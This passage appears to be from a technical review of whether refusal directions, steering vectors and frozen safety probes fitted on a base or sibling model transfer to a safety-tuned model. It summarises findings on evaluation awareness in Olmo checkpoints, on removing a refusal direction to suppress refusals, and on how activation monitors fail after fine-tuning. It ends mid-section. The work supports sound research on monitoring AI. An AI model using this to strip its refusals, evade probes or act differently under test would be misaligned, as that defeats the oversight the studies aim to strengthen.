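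Transfer failed completely on the first-generation Gemma 2B, probably because the weights of its base and chat versions are unusually far apart. Anyone with both sets of weights can compare them before relying on a sibling model.

### Feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Their dictionaries had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time. They measured the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction missed.

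The base dictionary did 7–8% worse on the chat model with chat text than on the base model with ordinary text. About 5% came from the change of text and only 2–3% from the change of model. There was hardly any drop in the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data. If they are right, a Qwen base model is already partway to being a chat model.

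Galichin and colleagues tested whether a base dictionary transfers only because the two models' activations are nearly identical. They ran both models on the same text and kept only the tokens where the two activations had a *cosine* below 0.9, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Even on these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was, with a squared error 0.3 to 0.7 times as large.

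On the same tokens, however, the two models activated different features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, lay between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per model, that is about 18 to 67 shared features. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate and adds few new ones.

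The overlap figures may exaggerate the change. A dictionary of 65,536 entries can contain near-duplicates, and a small shift in the activation may replace one entry with another that means almost the same thing. The figures also describe only tokens chosen because the models disagreed.

The same researchers then studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the chat model's average activation on harmful instructions and subtracted its average on harmless ones. The resulting vector is called a *refusal direction*. Removing it stops refusals, and adding it causes them. They tried to rebuild this vector from features in the base dictionary, once with the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model and once with the 64 that responded most in the base model. Only five features were in both sets.

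The features chosen from the chat model gave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the true refusal direction. Removing this vector from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, about the same effect as removing the true direction. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. The features chosen from the base model gave a vector with a similarity of 0.34. Removing that vector left about 70% of answers to harmful requests safe, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests less than 5% of the time.

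So the base dictionary contained vectors that could drive refusal, but harmful requests did not activate most of them in the base model. An evaluator who tries to find the tuned model's refusal mechanism by studying how the base model responds to harmful requests could easily examine the wrong vectors.

This evidence is also consistent with new features. A cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26), and some of the rest may be new. Instruction format may also explain part of the difference between the two sets of features, because the chat activation came from the end of a chat template and the base activation from a line break.

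### Crosscoders and the search for new features

A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on the base and chat models at once. Each feature has one strength for a given token but two dictionary vectors, one for each model. If the vector is long in the chat model and almost zero in the base model, the feature counts as specific to chat training. Minder and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders to look for such features. Galichin and colleagues cite similar work that found features for tool use and apologies in instruction-tuned models, and a related method that isolated refusal features.

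These results seem to contradict feature drift, but each method is biased towards the result it produces. A base dictionary can describe the chat model only in terms of the base model's features, so anything new appears as reconstruction error. A crosscoder is trained to use few, short vectors, so it may shrink a weak base-model vector to zero and make an old feature look new. Galichin and colleagues found that base dictionaries did about 9% worse on chat activations than dictionaries trained on the chat models, and new features could account for some of that gap. The most likely explanation is that chat training reuses most features, changes when they activate, and adds a few that may matter a great deal for safety behaviour.

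### When in post-training the change happens

Researchers can trace the changes to particular stages of post-training in the Olmo family, whose intermediate checkpoints are public.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied how models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use. They used 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025), where one prompt in each pair introduces a real user and the other an AI evaluator. For each model, they averaged the difference in activations between the paired prompts to get a direction. They computed this direction for the base version of Olmo 3, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after preference training, and the final reasoning model.

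The base model's direction had a cosine of 0.72 with the later ones in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion-parameter model. These correspond to angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Among the three post-trained checkpoints the cosine was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. Almost all of the turn therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning. The direction also separated test prompts from real users' prompts better after that stage, with little further change. (The corresponding rotation for harmful requests matters more for a frozen safety probe.)

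The models' behaviour kept changing after the direction had largely settled. Heidari and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 3,000 answers from each checkpoint for signs that the model thought it was being tested. In the 32-billion-parameter model, such signs appeared in 0.9% of answers from the base version, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% at the end of training. Most of these signs were weak or ambiguous. Adding the direction to the activations also affected the answers more strongly at each later stage. A supervised checkpoint could therefore give almost exactly the right direction for a probe and still show these signs about half as often as the final model.

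Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found a similar jump on a different task. Their prompts assigned a task to each of several named entities, added distracting text, and ended with a question about one entity's task. A probe was used to read the answer from the activation at the last token. In OLMo-2-7B, the probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. The model's own errors fell from 194 to 58 in 400 trials after fine-tuning, and then only to 49 and 48 at the next two training stages.

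An accuracy of 0.953 leaves little room for further gains, so the levelling off doesn't prove that later training changed nothing. The authors also acknowledge that they had not yet fully released the code and raw data behind these figures. Still, two quite different properties changed most at the same stage.

Supervised fine-tuning may change the model more than preference training does because it introduces the chat format, which the base model has seen much less of, or because it often uses far more examples. It may also have a larger effect because it comes first, when there is most to change. These comparisons can't separate the explanations, because each stage starts from the result of the previous one.

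Reinforcement learning can also change activations without a supervised stage before it. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a version of Olmo 3 7B trained from the base model with rewards for correct code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Part of the frozen probe's drop therefore came from a poorer match with the changed model. Because this run began from the base model, we can't tell from it how far the same rewards would change a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

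### How the training method shapes refusal

Two developers can teach a model to refuse the same requests by different methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tested whether this leads to the same mechanism inside the model. They started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B and trained each in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning on example answers;
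- supervised fine-tuning on answers preceded by written reasoning about whether the request is safe;
- ORPO, a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test that each model answered harmfully, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests in the XSTest set that it refused.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
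|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5 / 6.0 | 72.1 / 0.4 | 33.3 / 17.2 |
| Supervised | 34.3 / 59.6 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.4 / 62.4 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 6.7 / 42.8 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 4.3 / 24.0 |
| ORPO | 1.2 / 34.4 | 0.0 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

To compare the mechanisms, Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, each training method moved this direction away from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions for plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO stayed closer to each other than to the direction for supervised fine-tuning with reasoning. In Gemma's late layers, the cosine similarity between the plain fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72.

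They then used *activation patching* to find which parts of each model cause refusal. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed. On their scale, 1 means the replacement makes the model respond as it does to the harmless prompt, and 0 means it has no effect. A negative value means the component had been suppressing refusal.

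In Llama, the component with the strongest effect on refusal after plain supervised fine-tuning was an attention head in layer 30 (one of several units in a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens), with an effect of −0.33. After training with reasoning, the strongest component was the MLP in layer 31, with an effect of +0.90, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Gemma, plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, with effects between +0.24 and +0.47, while training with reasoning produced a few uneven MLP effects. In Qwen, MLPs had the strongest effects after every training method.

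These differences affect how the models respond to interventions. Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to activations to make the models refuse more. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, adding it at the layers where it was most prominent cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points and left general knowledge intact. In every Llama version, adding it strongly enough to make a difference destroyed the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions. An edit developed on one sibling may therefore have quite a different effect on a tuned model with another training history.

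The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the training method, because the methods also used different data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts built from a safety dataset, while the two supervised methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They checked the stability of their measurements by resampling the test prompts, which doesn't show how much two runs of the same method would differ. When they ran one Gemma checkpoint twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. All the models had 8 or 9 billion parameters.

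For estimating suppressed behaviour, changes to a model's refusal mechanism are less of a problem than changes to what it would answer. The evaluator wants to know what the tuned model would say if it did not refuse, and the refusal mechanism could change a good deal without affecting that. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Du and colleagues (2025) in which post-training moved the refusal direction but kept the representation of knowledge. That pattern would support using the sibling for questions of fact. It gives less reason to trust a sibling on dispositions, which post-training is often meant to change.

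### Steering vectors as causal evidence

Two models can have similar directions but use them differently, so a stronger test is to add a vector from one model (a *steering vector*) to the other's activations and see whether behaviour changes in the same way as in the first model.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning. They froze all of a model's weights, added one vector per layer, and adjusted only these vectors with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They then inserted the vectors from one model into a related one and computed a normalised gain:

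gain = (score with the other model's vectors − score with none) / (score with its own vectors − score with none).

A gain of 1 means that the borrowed vectors work as well as the model's own, and 0 means that they do nothing.

| Family | Base model's vectors in the instruction-tuned model | Instruction-tuned model's vectors in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
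| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

All six gains are positive, so vectors fitted to each model also have a useful effect in the layers of its relative. This is hard to explain unless the two models share some of the relevant directions. The column with the better results is the one that applies when working from a base model to a tuned one.

The asymmetry may arise because the base model has more to learn. With its own vectors, it can learn both to solve problems and to set out an answer, whereas the instruction-tuned model doesn't need to learn the second skill. Sinii and colleagues don't test this explanation.

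Some of the gain that the vectors transfer between models may come from a good opening to the answer rather than from reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained at the last layer worked mainly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word after the prompt, without the vector, gave about three quarters of the same improvement.

Normalisation also hides the size of the effect. If a model's own vectors add only 4 points, a gain of 0.94 is less than 4 points, but if they add 20, a gain of 0.36 is over 7 points. Transfer can fail within a model family. Vectors from the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B made the instruction-tuned version worse, with a gain of −0.34.

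Stolfo and colleagues got a more favourable result when they moved vectors from instruction-tuned models to base models. They computed each vector by giving a model the same requests with and without an instruction, such as "answer in JSON", and averaging the difference in activations. In Gemma 2 2B, vectors from the instruction-tuned model made the base model follow format instructions better than the base model's own vectors did. In the 9-billion-parameter version, the instruction-tuned model's vector for brevity shortened the base model's answers, and scaling it up shortened them more. Instruction tuning may have made these directions cleaner while leaving them usable in the base model.

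These experiments concern mathematics, format and length, which developers have no reason to suppress through safety training. They make it plausible that base and tuned models also share directions for harmful content, but that needs to be tested separately.

### Choosing a sibling

The stage comparisons suggest that a base model is often not the closest available sibling. In Olmo 3, a direction fitted after supervised fine-tuning is almost the same as the final model's, while the base model's is 34 to 44 degrees away. The levelling off in OLMo-2 also supports this. An evaluator who wants to train a probe and has a supervised checkpoint should at least compare it with the base model.

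However, a supervised checkpoint will also refuse if the developer put refusals into the fine-tuning examples. Its similarity to the tuned model then comes partly from having had some of the same safety training. Such a checkpoint may be a good source for a probe of the request's content but a poor one for a behavioural test.

A helpful-only model should avoid that problem while sharing the tuned model's chat format and instruction-following training. It is therefore plausibly closer to the tuned model internally than the base model is, but none of the experiments above includes a helpful-only model. How close it is may also depend on how the developer made it. For example, if the developer trained the finished model further by rewarding compliance, the helpful-only model starts from the tuned weights and moves away from them by an unknown amount.

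The missing comparison would fit directions for the same concepts in the base model, the supervised checkpoint, the helpful-only model and the tuned model, and measure the angles between them. It should cover harmful requests and the suppressed answers, since evaluation awareness and remembering which task belongs to whom are poor substitutes. It should also add each sibling's direction to the tuned model's activations, because the Olmo 3 results show that a direction can stay the same while its effect on behaviour keeps growing.

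## How well a frozen probe ranks inputs in the tuned model

Post-training can rotate the direction that separates two classes of prompts, as it did in Olmo 3, but a frozen probe keeps its old direction. The probe can still rank harmful requests above harmless ones if enough of the difference between the two classes lies along that old direction. Results on labelled prompts range from no loss in ranking ability to probes that have become useless.

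### Training on one model and scoring on another

Some coordinates of an activation have much larger values than others, so researchers usually *standardise* them before they train a probe: they subtract each coordinate's mean over the training prompts and divide by its standard deviation. If coordinate i has mean m_i and standard deviation s_i, the probe's score is

score(x) = Σ w_i · (x_i − m_i) / s_i + b.

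A frozen probe scores the tuned model's activations at the same layer, using the weights w, bias b, means m and standard deviations s fitted on the sibling. Re-estimating the means on the tuned model would add the same constant to every score, so the AUC would not change. Re-estimating the standard deviations would change how much each coordinate counts, which could change the ranking.

Researchers have to choose the layer using the sibling's data. Trying every layer on the tuned model and reporting the best one would overstate how well probes transfer. Both models should also receive the same text in the same format, or the result will reflect differences in the input as well as differences between the models.

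Interpreting the frozen probe's AUC on the tuned model requires two comparisons. Comparing it with the probe's AUC on the sibling shows whether the probe ranks inputs less accurately on the tuned model. Comparing it with the AUC of a probe trained on the tuned model shows how much of the available separation the frozen probe misses. The frozen probe can have a higher AUC on the tuned model than on the sibling and still fall well short of the probe trained on the tuned model.

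### Four base models and eight successors

Tsatsos trained a probe for unsafe requests on each of four base models and applied it to two successors of that model. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which means training the same base further on text from a stronger model. The prompts came from XSTest, which uses the same alarming words in safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and unsafe ones, such as "How can I kill a person?"

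XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, in 18 types. Tsatsos merged the types into eight groups, keeping safe prompts with the unsafe prompts that share their wording. He trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this for each group, so the test prompts were always of a kind absent from the training data. He chose the layer using the seven training groups, fed every model raw text, and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens.

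The table gives the average AUC over the eight rounds, and the rotation between the base model's and the successor's safe-to-unsafe directions.

| Base model | Frozen probe on the base | Chat model: frozen / own / rotation | Distilled model: frozen / own / rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 / 0.899 / 34° | 0.875 / 0.881 / 35° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.925 / 0.948 / 24° | 0.897 / 0.930 / 35° |
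| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 / 0.951 / 17° | 0.903 / 0.923 / 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 / 0.948 / 17° | 0.942 / 0.958 / 31° |

The frozen probe's AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Seven of the eight 95% intervals include zero, and the exception is a gain on the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B. A real loss is still possible, since the interval for the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B extends down to −0.045. The true uncertainty is also larger than the intervals indicate, because any two of the eight rounds share six of their seven training groups.

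Probes trained on the tuned model itself outperformed the frozen ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033. In Qwen2.5-14B, chat training made the two classes easier to tell apart, but the frozen probe captured only about half of that improvement.

Tsatsos then trained each probe on all of XSTest and scored 2,474 prompts from other sources. OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal, supplied 1,319 harmless requests that sound harmful and 655 requests that its moderation judged toxic. The remaining 500 were everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. He computed the AUC on the two OR-Bench groups. The AUC for the base models was lower here, between 0.669 and 0.840, but applying the probes to a successor changed it by only −0.015 to +0.053, and it rose for all four chat models.

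On the same data, the own probes scored about 0.06 higher than the frozen probes in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. A comparison with the base model alone would not show this gap. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, the frozen probe scored higher, at 0.763 compared with 0.735 for the own probe. An own probe is therefore a useful reference but not an upper limit, at least on prompts from a source it was not trained on.

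### Why a rotation of 30 degrees costs so little

A rotation of 30 degrees sounds like enough to ruin a fixed classifier. A simple model shows how much AUC it should cost.

Suppose a probe's scores for safe prompts follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. The scores for unsafe prompts have the same shape, with a mean that is d′σ higher. The number d′ is the *separation* of the classes, measured in standard deviations. Now draw one prompt from each class and subtract the safe score from the unsafe one. The difference is also Gaussian, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ, because the variances add. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

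AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Suppose the tuned model's activations for the two classes form two round clouds of equal size, and the line between their centres is at an angle θ to the frozen probe's direction. Projecting the clouds onto the probe's direction multiplies the distance between their centres by cos θ but leaves their spread unchanged, because a round cloud has the same spread in every direction. The frozen probe's separation is therefore d′·cos θ, where d′ is the separation the tuned model's own probe would get.

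Much of the apparent robustness in the table is what geometry predicts. For an own probe with an AUC of 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.282, so d′ is 1.812. With θ = 30°, cos θ is 0.866 and the separation falls to 1.570. Dividing by √2 gives 1.110, and Φ(1.110) is about 0.87, so the rotation should lower the AUC by about 0.03. By the same calculation, the AUC would be about 0.85 at 35° and 0.74 at 60°, and would not fall to chance until 90°.

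In the distilled models, however, the loss was even smaller than predicted. On XSTest, the frozen probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation achieved by the models' own probes, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the cosines. Tsatsos suggests this is likely because movement at right angles to a probe's weights does not change its output.

In a two-coordinate example, the probe uses only the first coordinate. In the sibling, the class centres lie 2 units apart along that coordinate, and each class has a spread of 1. Further training then moves the class centres 1.15 units apart in the second coordinate. This turns the line between the centres by 30° but changes none of the probe's scores, so the frozen probe's AUC stays the same.

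The tuned model's own probe can also use the second coordinate. If the spread there is also 1, its separation is √(2² + 1.15²) ≈ 2.31, and the frozen probe keeps 2/2.31 ≈ 87% of that, as the cosine predicts. If the spread there is 3, the new gap is small relative to the spread, so the own probe's separation is only about 2.04 and the frozen probe keeps 98% of it. A frozen probe can therefore lose less than the cosine suggests when training moves the classes apart in a direction where prompts already vary widely.

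The same reasoning also allows for larger losses than predicted, and some chat models had them. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the direction had turned by only 17°, which should have left 95% of the separation, but the frozen probe kept about 88%. Of the four chat models, some kept more separation than predicted and others kept less. The better-than-predicted result for the distilled models is based on four averages, and Tsatsos calls it exploratory.

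The angle between the two models' directions is a poor substitute for measuring the AUC, because the eight angles showed no clear relation to the eight changes in AUC. Angles also depend on the units of the coordinates, so Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing directions. Without that step, a few coordinates with huge values dominated the result, and the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 between rounds.

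A rotation also does not show that training targeted the representation of harm. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". During distillation, these directions rotated by an amount comparable to the rotation of the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated further.

### Whether the probe reads more than the words

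A frozen probe could also succeed by mainly detecting words like "kill" and "bomb". Both models receive the same words and have to represent them somewhere, so such a probe might work on almost any successor. Its success would not show that the successor had kept the sibling's representation of harm. Researchers can check for this with a *text-only baseline*, a classifier that is given the prompt but no activations.

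Tsatsos used classifiers that count words or short strings of characters and give more weight to rare ones. On XSTest, the best of them reached an AUC of 0.728, while a classifier that used only prompt length reached 0.508, close to chance. The base models' probes beat the best text classifier in every round for every family, by 0.15 to 0.20 on average. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B.

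The base models' probes partly detect the appearance of harm. At their default threshold of zero, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of the everyday instructions, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sound harmful.

The choice of harmless prompts can therefore determine how good a probe looks. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with everyday instructions instead of alarming ones, every probe had an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998. A high AUC on such an easy comparison is weak evidence that a representation of harm has survived safety training.

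Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made the strongest case that probes detect wording. They trained probes on the last token's activation in chat models from three families, taking the malicious and harmless prompts from different datasets. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also over 95% accurate in most cases, which suggests that the datasets differ in style as well as harmfulness.

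GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of the malicious prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of those from two of the datasets as harmless. In a separate test, the probes misclassified 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts as malicious.

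Probes seem to generalise poorly with or without safety training. Wang and colleagues trained probes separately on base and chat models and tested them on malicious prompts from an unfamiliar dataset. The probes caught 33% to 47% of the prompts in the base models and 34% to 43% in the chat models. If an evaluator trains a probe on the sibling with badly chosen prompts, the probe will probably rely on the same shortcuts in the tuned model.

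These low figures come from a fixed threshold on a test set with only one class, so they do not show how badly the ranking failed. The models correctly classified at least 96% of the prompts in four datasets when asked directly whether each was safe. They could evidently tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, but the probes had learned an easier distinction. In XSTest, a prompt's wording is a less useful clue to whether it is safe, which may be why Tsatsos's probes beat his text classifier so clearly there.

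A frozen probe with a respectable AUC may still rank inputs only slightly better than a text-only baseline. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) applied probes from Llama 3.1 8B to deliberately compromised versions of the model. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, against 0.813 for a text-only baseline.

### Larger losses after small fine-tunes

The choice of training prompts does not seem to be the only thing that matters, because many frozen probes clearly deteriorated in a benchmark of routine updates. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested them after 12 kinds of update.

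Some of the updates were *quantisation*, which stores the weights with fewer bits so that the model needs fewer resources to run. The others were fine-tunes with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Duan tested models with the additional weights kept separate and with them merged in. A variant called QLoRA applies the same method to a quantised model. The fine-tuning was for general instruction following, safe refusal or the removal of personal information.

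Duan tested 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, property, update, layer and training sample. The probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of the quantisation cells, 43% of the LoRA cells (merged or not) and 54% of the QLoRA cells. It fell below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, in about 14% of the fine-tuning cells and none of the quantisation cells.

The property that the probe detects mattered just as much:

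| Property | Median AUC before the update | Median change | Cells with a large drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% |
| "Refusal-compliance" | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% |

These percentages include the quantisation cells, which are a third of the total and where probes rarely failed. The fine-tuned models are the closer comparison for an evaluator using a sibling model. Quantisation produced only 16 large drops in all, so the rate of large drops among the fine-tuned models must be at least 82% for personal information. The rate for refusal-compliance can be at most 12%.

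The fixed cut-off of 0.05 exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a probe with an AUC near 1 has to deteriorate much more before its drop counts as large. Measured by d′, a 0.05 drop in AUC removes about 19% of the separation when the AUC starts at 0.848, but about 35% when it starts at 0.993. On the same measure, the median changes are losses of roughly 31% for personal information and 8% for refusal-compliance, which is still a considerable difference.

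The number of cells also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Duan tested 21 combinations of model and update, and results across the six layers and five training samples within each combination are probably correlated. The high-stakes prompts were synthetic.

Duan then trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the updates had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels by fitting a map between the two models' activations. Three safety adapters trained from different random starts gave similar losses in AUC, so a single unlucky run probably doesn't explain the result.

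All of these updates started from a chat model, whereas Tsatsos started from a base model. They most resemble the further training that turns a tuned model into a less-constrained sibling, such as the training OpenAI did to get a helpful-only version of gpt-oss. An evaluator who trained a probe on such a sibling would have to apply it to the model from before that training. Duan's results are a reason not to assume that the probe will transfer reliably just because the extra training was brief.

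### Why the studies disagree

Frozen probes have also performed poorly when moved from a base model to its chat version. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) uses probes to detect requests that improperly seek private information. In one scenario, an AI agent holding a patient's records answers an insurance agent, who may ask about the latest hospital visit but not about the rest of the patient's medical history. Das and Fioretto trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B and applied them to its instruct version. Accuracy fell at most layers, although probes at several later layers still worked well. Two other pairs of Qwen2.5 models gave similar results, and Das and Fioretto advise retraining probes after fine-tuning.

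In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested the same two models with a probe for harmful requests. Its AUC was 0.909 on the base model and 0.913 on the instruct version. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006 across their 18 main tests on pairs of public models.

Some of this conflict may come from the choice of metric. Das and Fioretto report accuracy, which depends on a threshold. If fine-tuning raised every score by the same amount, accuracy could fall sharply while the ranking stayed the same. A uniform shift probably isn't the whole explanation, since they also found that the scores of malicious and harmless prompts separated less cleanly in the instruct version. The AUC for the same probes would show how much the ranking worsened.

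The best-tested explanation for the differing results is that the probes detect different properties. Duan compared four properties on the same models, updates and layers, and the probe for personal information failed far more often than the others. Das and Fioretto also studied privacy, but their probe looked for improper intent rather than personal details in the text. Duan's most stable probe used prompts from XSTest, as Tsatsos did, and both found that little ranking performance was lost on them. Duan suggests that personal details may occupy directions in which activations vary little, so that fine-tuning displaces them more easily. But Duan used a different dataset for each property, so the prompts could explain part of the difference.

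The property cannot fully explain the difference in results, however. Duan's probe for harmful requests used the WildGuardMix dataset, and its AUC dropped by at least 0.05 in 36% of cells. Eleven of Shire and Kim's main tests used the same dataset, and none of their AUCs changed by more than 0.005.

Duan's use of a fixed set of layers, including some that nobody would choose for a working probe, doesn't seem to account for this. Shire and Kim also tested every second layer in their first group of models, and only two of the 156 combinations of layer, models and dataset had a large drop or an AUC below 0.70. Tsatsos tested all layers with a simpler reader, and the largest loss at any layer was 0.030.

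The type of update may also matter. Duan compared quantisation with fine-tuning directly and found that quantisation degrades probes far less. Differences among kinds of training are less clear. Full chat training should change a model at least as much as a small LoRA adapter does, yet Tsatsos's probes still worked after it. Reinforcement learning alone has given opposite results. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that it left activations almost identical and changed the AUC by at most 0.002, but a frozen probe lost much of its accuracy in the version of Olmo 3 that Ravulapalli and Chadha followed. The type of training evidently does not determine by itself how far the activations move.

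Chat format seems to be a smaller problem for ranking. In Shire and Kim's second group of nine tests, the chat models received their normal templates, and the AUC still hardly changed. In one of these tests, the frozen probe's AUC went from 0.973 on the base version of OLMo-2 7B with raw text to 0.976 on its supervised fine-tuned successor with a chat template. Tsatsos's use of raw text is therefore unlikely to be the main reason his probes transferred, though one pair of models cannot rule it out.

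Another difference is regularisation, the penalty that training puts on large weights. With a weak penalty, a probe can rely on small differences that happen to separate the training prompts and that later training easily disturbs. A smaller value of the setting C means a stronger penalty. Shire and Kim used values of 0.001 or 0.003, chosen by validation. Tsatsos used the software's default of 1, as did Das and Fioretto, but the two studies got opposite results, so a weak penalty is not enough to make a probe fail. It may contribute when the property is fragile or there are few training prompts.

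Token pooling fits the overall pattern best. Duan and Das and Fioretto both read the activation of the last token and found substantial losses. Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message in their main tests, and neither found much loss. A plausible reason is that at the last token of a prompt, the model is preparing the first word of its reply, and post-training is meant to change how the model replies. Averaging over many tokens would dilute that change.

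But the studies that averaged over tokens also used different properties and updates, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of pooling. In 12 cells, Duan moved the probes from the prompt to the model's response and found a larger loss (0.082 against 0.030). This compares positions in the text, not one token with many. Tsatsos did not vary his eight-token window. A direct test would train two privacy probes on Qwen2.5-7B, one on the last token and one on an average over tokens, and compare their AUCs on the instruct version.

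For harmful requests, an evaluator can measure the frozen probe's AUC before this dispute is settled, using the same labelled prompts that would train a probe on the tuned model itself. A frozen probe is more useful for answers that the tuned model refuses to give, such as Gemma's figure for roofers, but its ranking there is hard to check, so the evaluator has to infer it from how probes perform on other properties. Duan found that failure rates differed sevenfold between properties, so a probe's success on harmful requests is weak evidence that another probe will work on withheld answers.

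## Why correct ranking does not give correct rates

A frozen probe with a good AUC puts the tuned model's inputs in roughly the right order, which is enough for an evaluator who wants to read the hundred most suspicious ones. But to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, the evaluator has to count the inputs that score at or above a threshold, and that count depends on the scores themselves as well as their order.

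Probes that predict a number have the same problem. Suppose a probe trained on Gemma's base version predicts each occupation's substance-abuse figure from the chat version's activations. If chat training has raised every prediction by 5 percentage points, the occupations will keep their order, but every figure will be too high.

### How a shift carries inputs across a threshold

Suppose further training adds the same vector δ to every prompt's activation. A linear probe's score then changes from w·x + b to

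w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ.

Every score moves by the constant w·δ, which leaves the AUC unchanged but can carry prompts across the threshold.

Strict thresholds are especially sensitive to shifts in the scores. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the rate to 3.4%, and a shift of one standard deviation raises it to 9.2%. With a threshold set for 5%, a shift of half a standard deviation raises the rate to 12.6%, which is about 2.5 times the target, compared with 3.4 times for the 1% threshold.

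*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) used artificial scores to compare a shift of this kind with a weaker signal. The shift left the AUC unchanged, but accuracy at a fixed threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. Weakening the signal relative to the noise reduced accuracy too, and lowered the AUC by up to 0.13. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. Because the scores were artificial, the experiment can't show how often either problem occurs in practice.

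### Eighteen tests on public models

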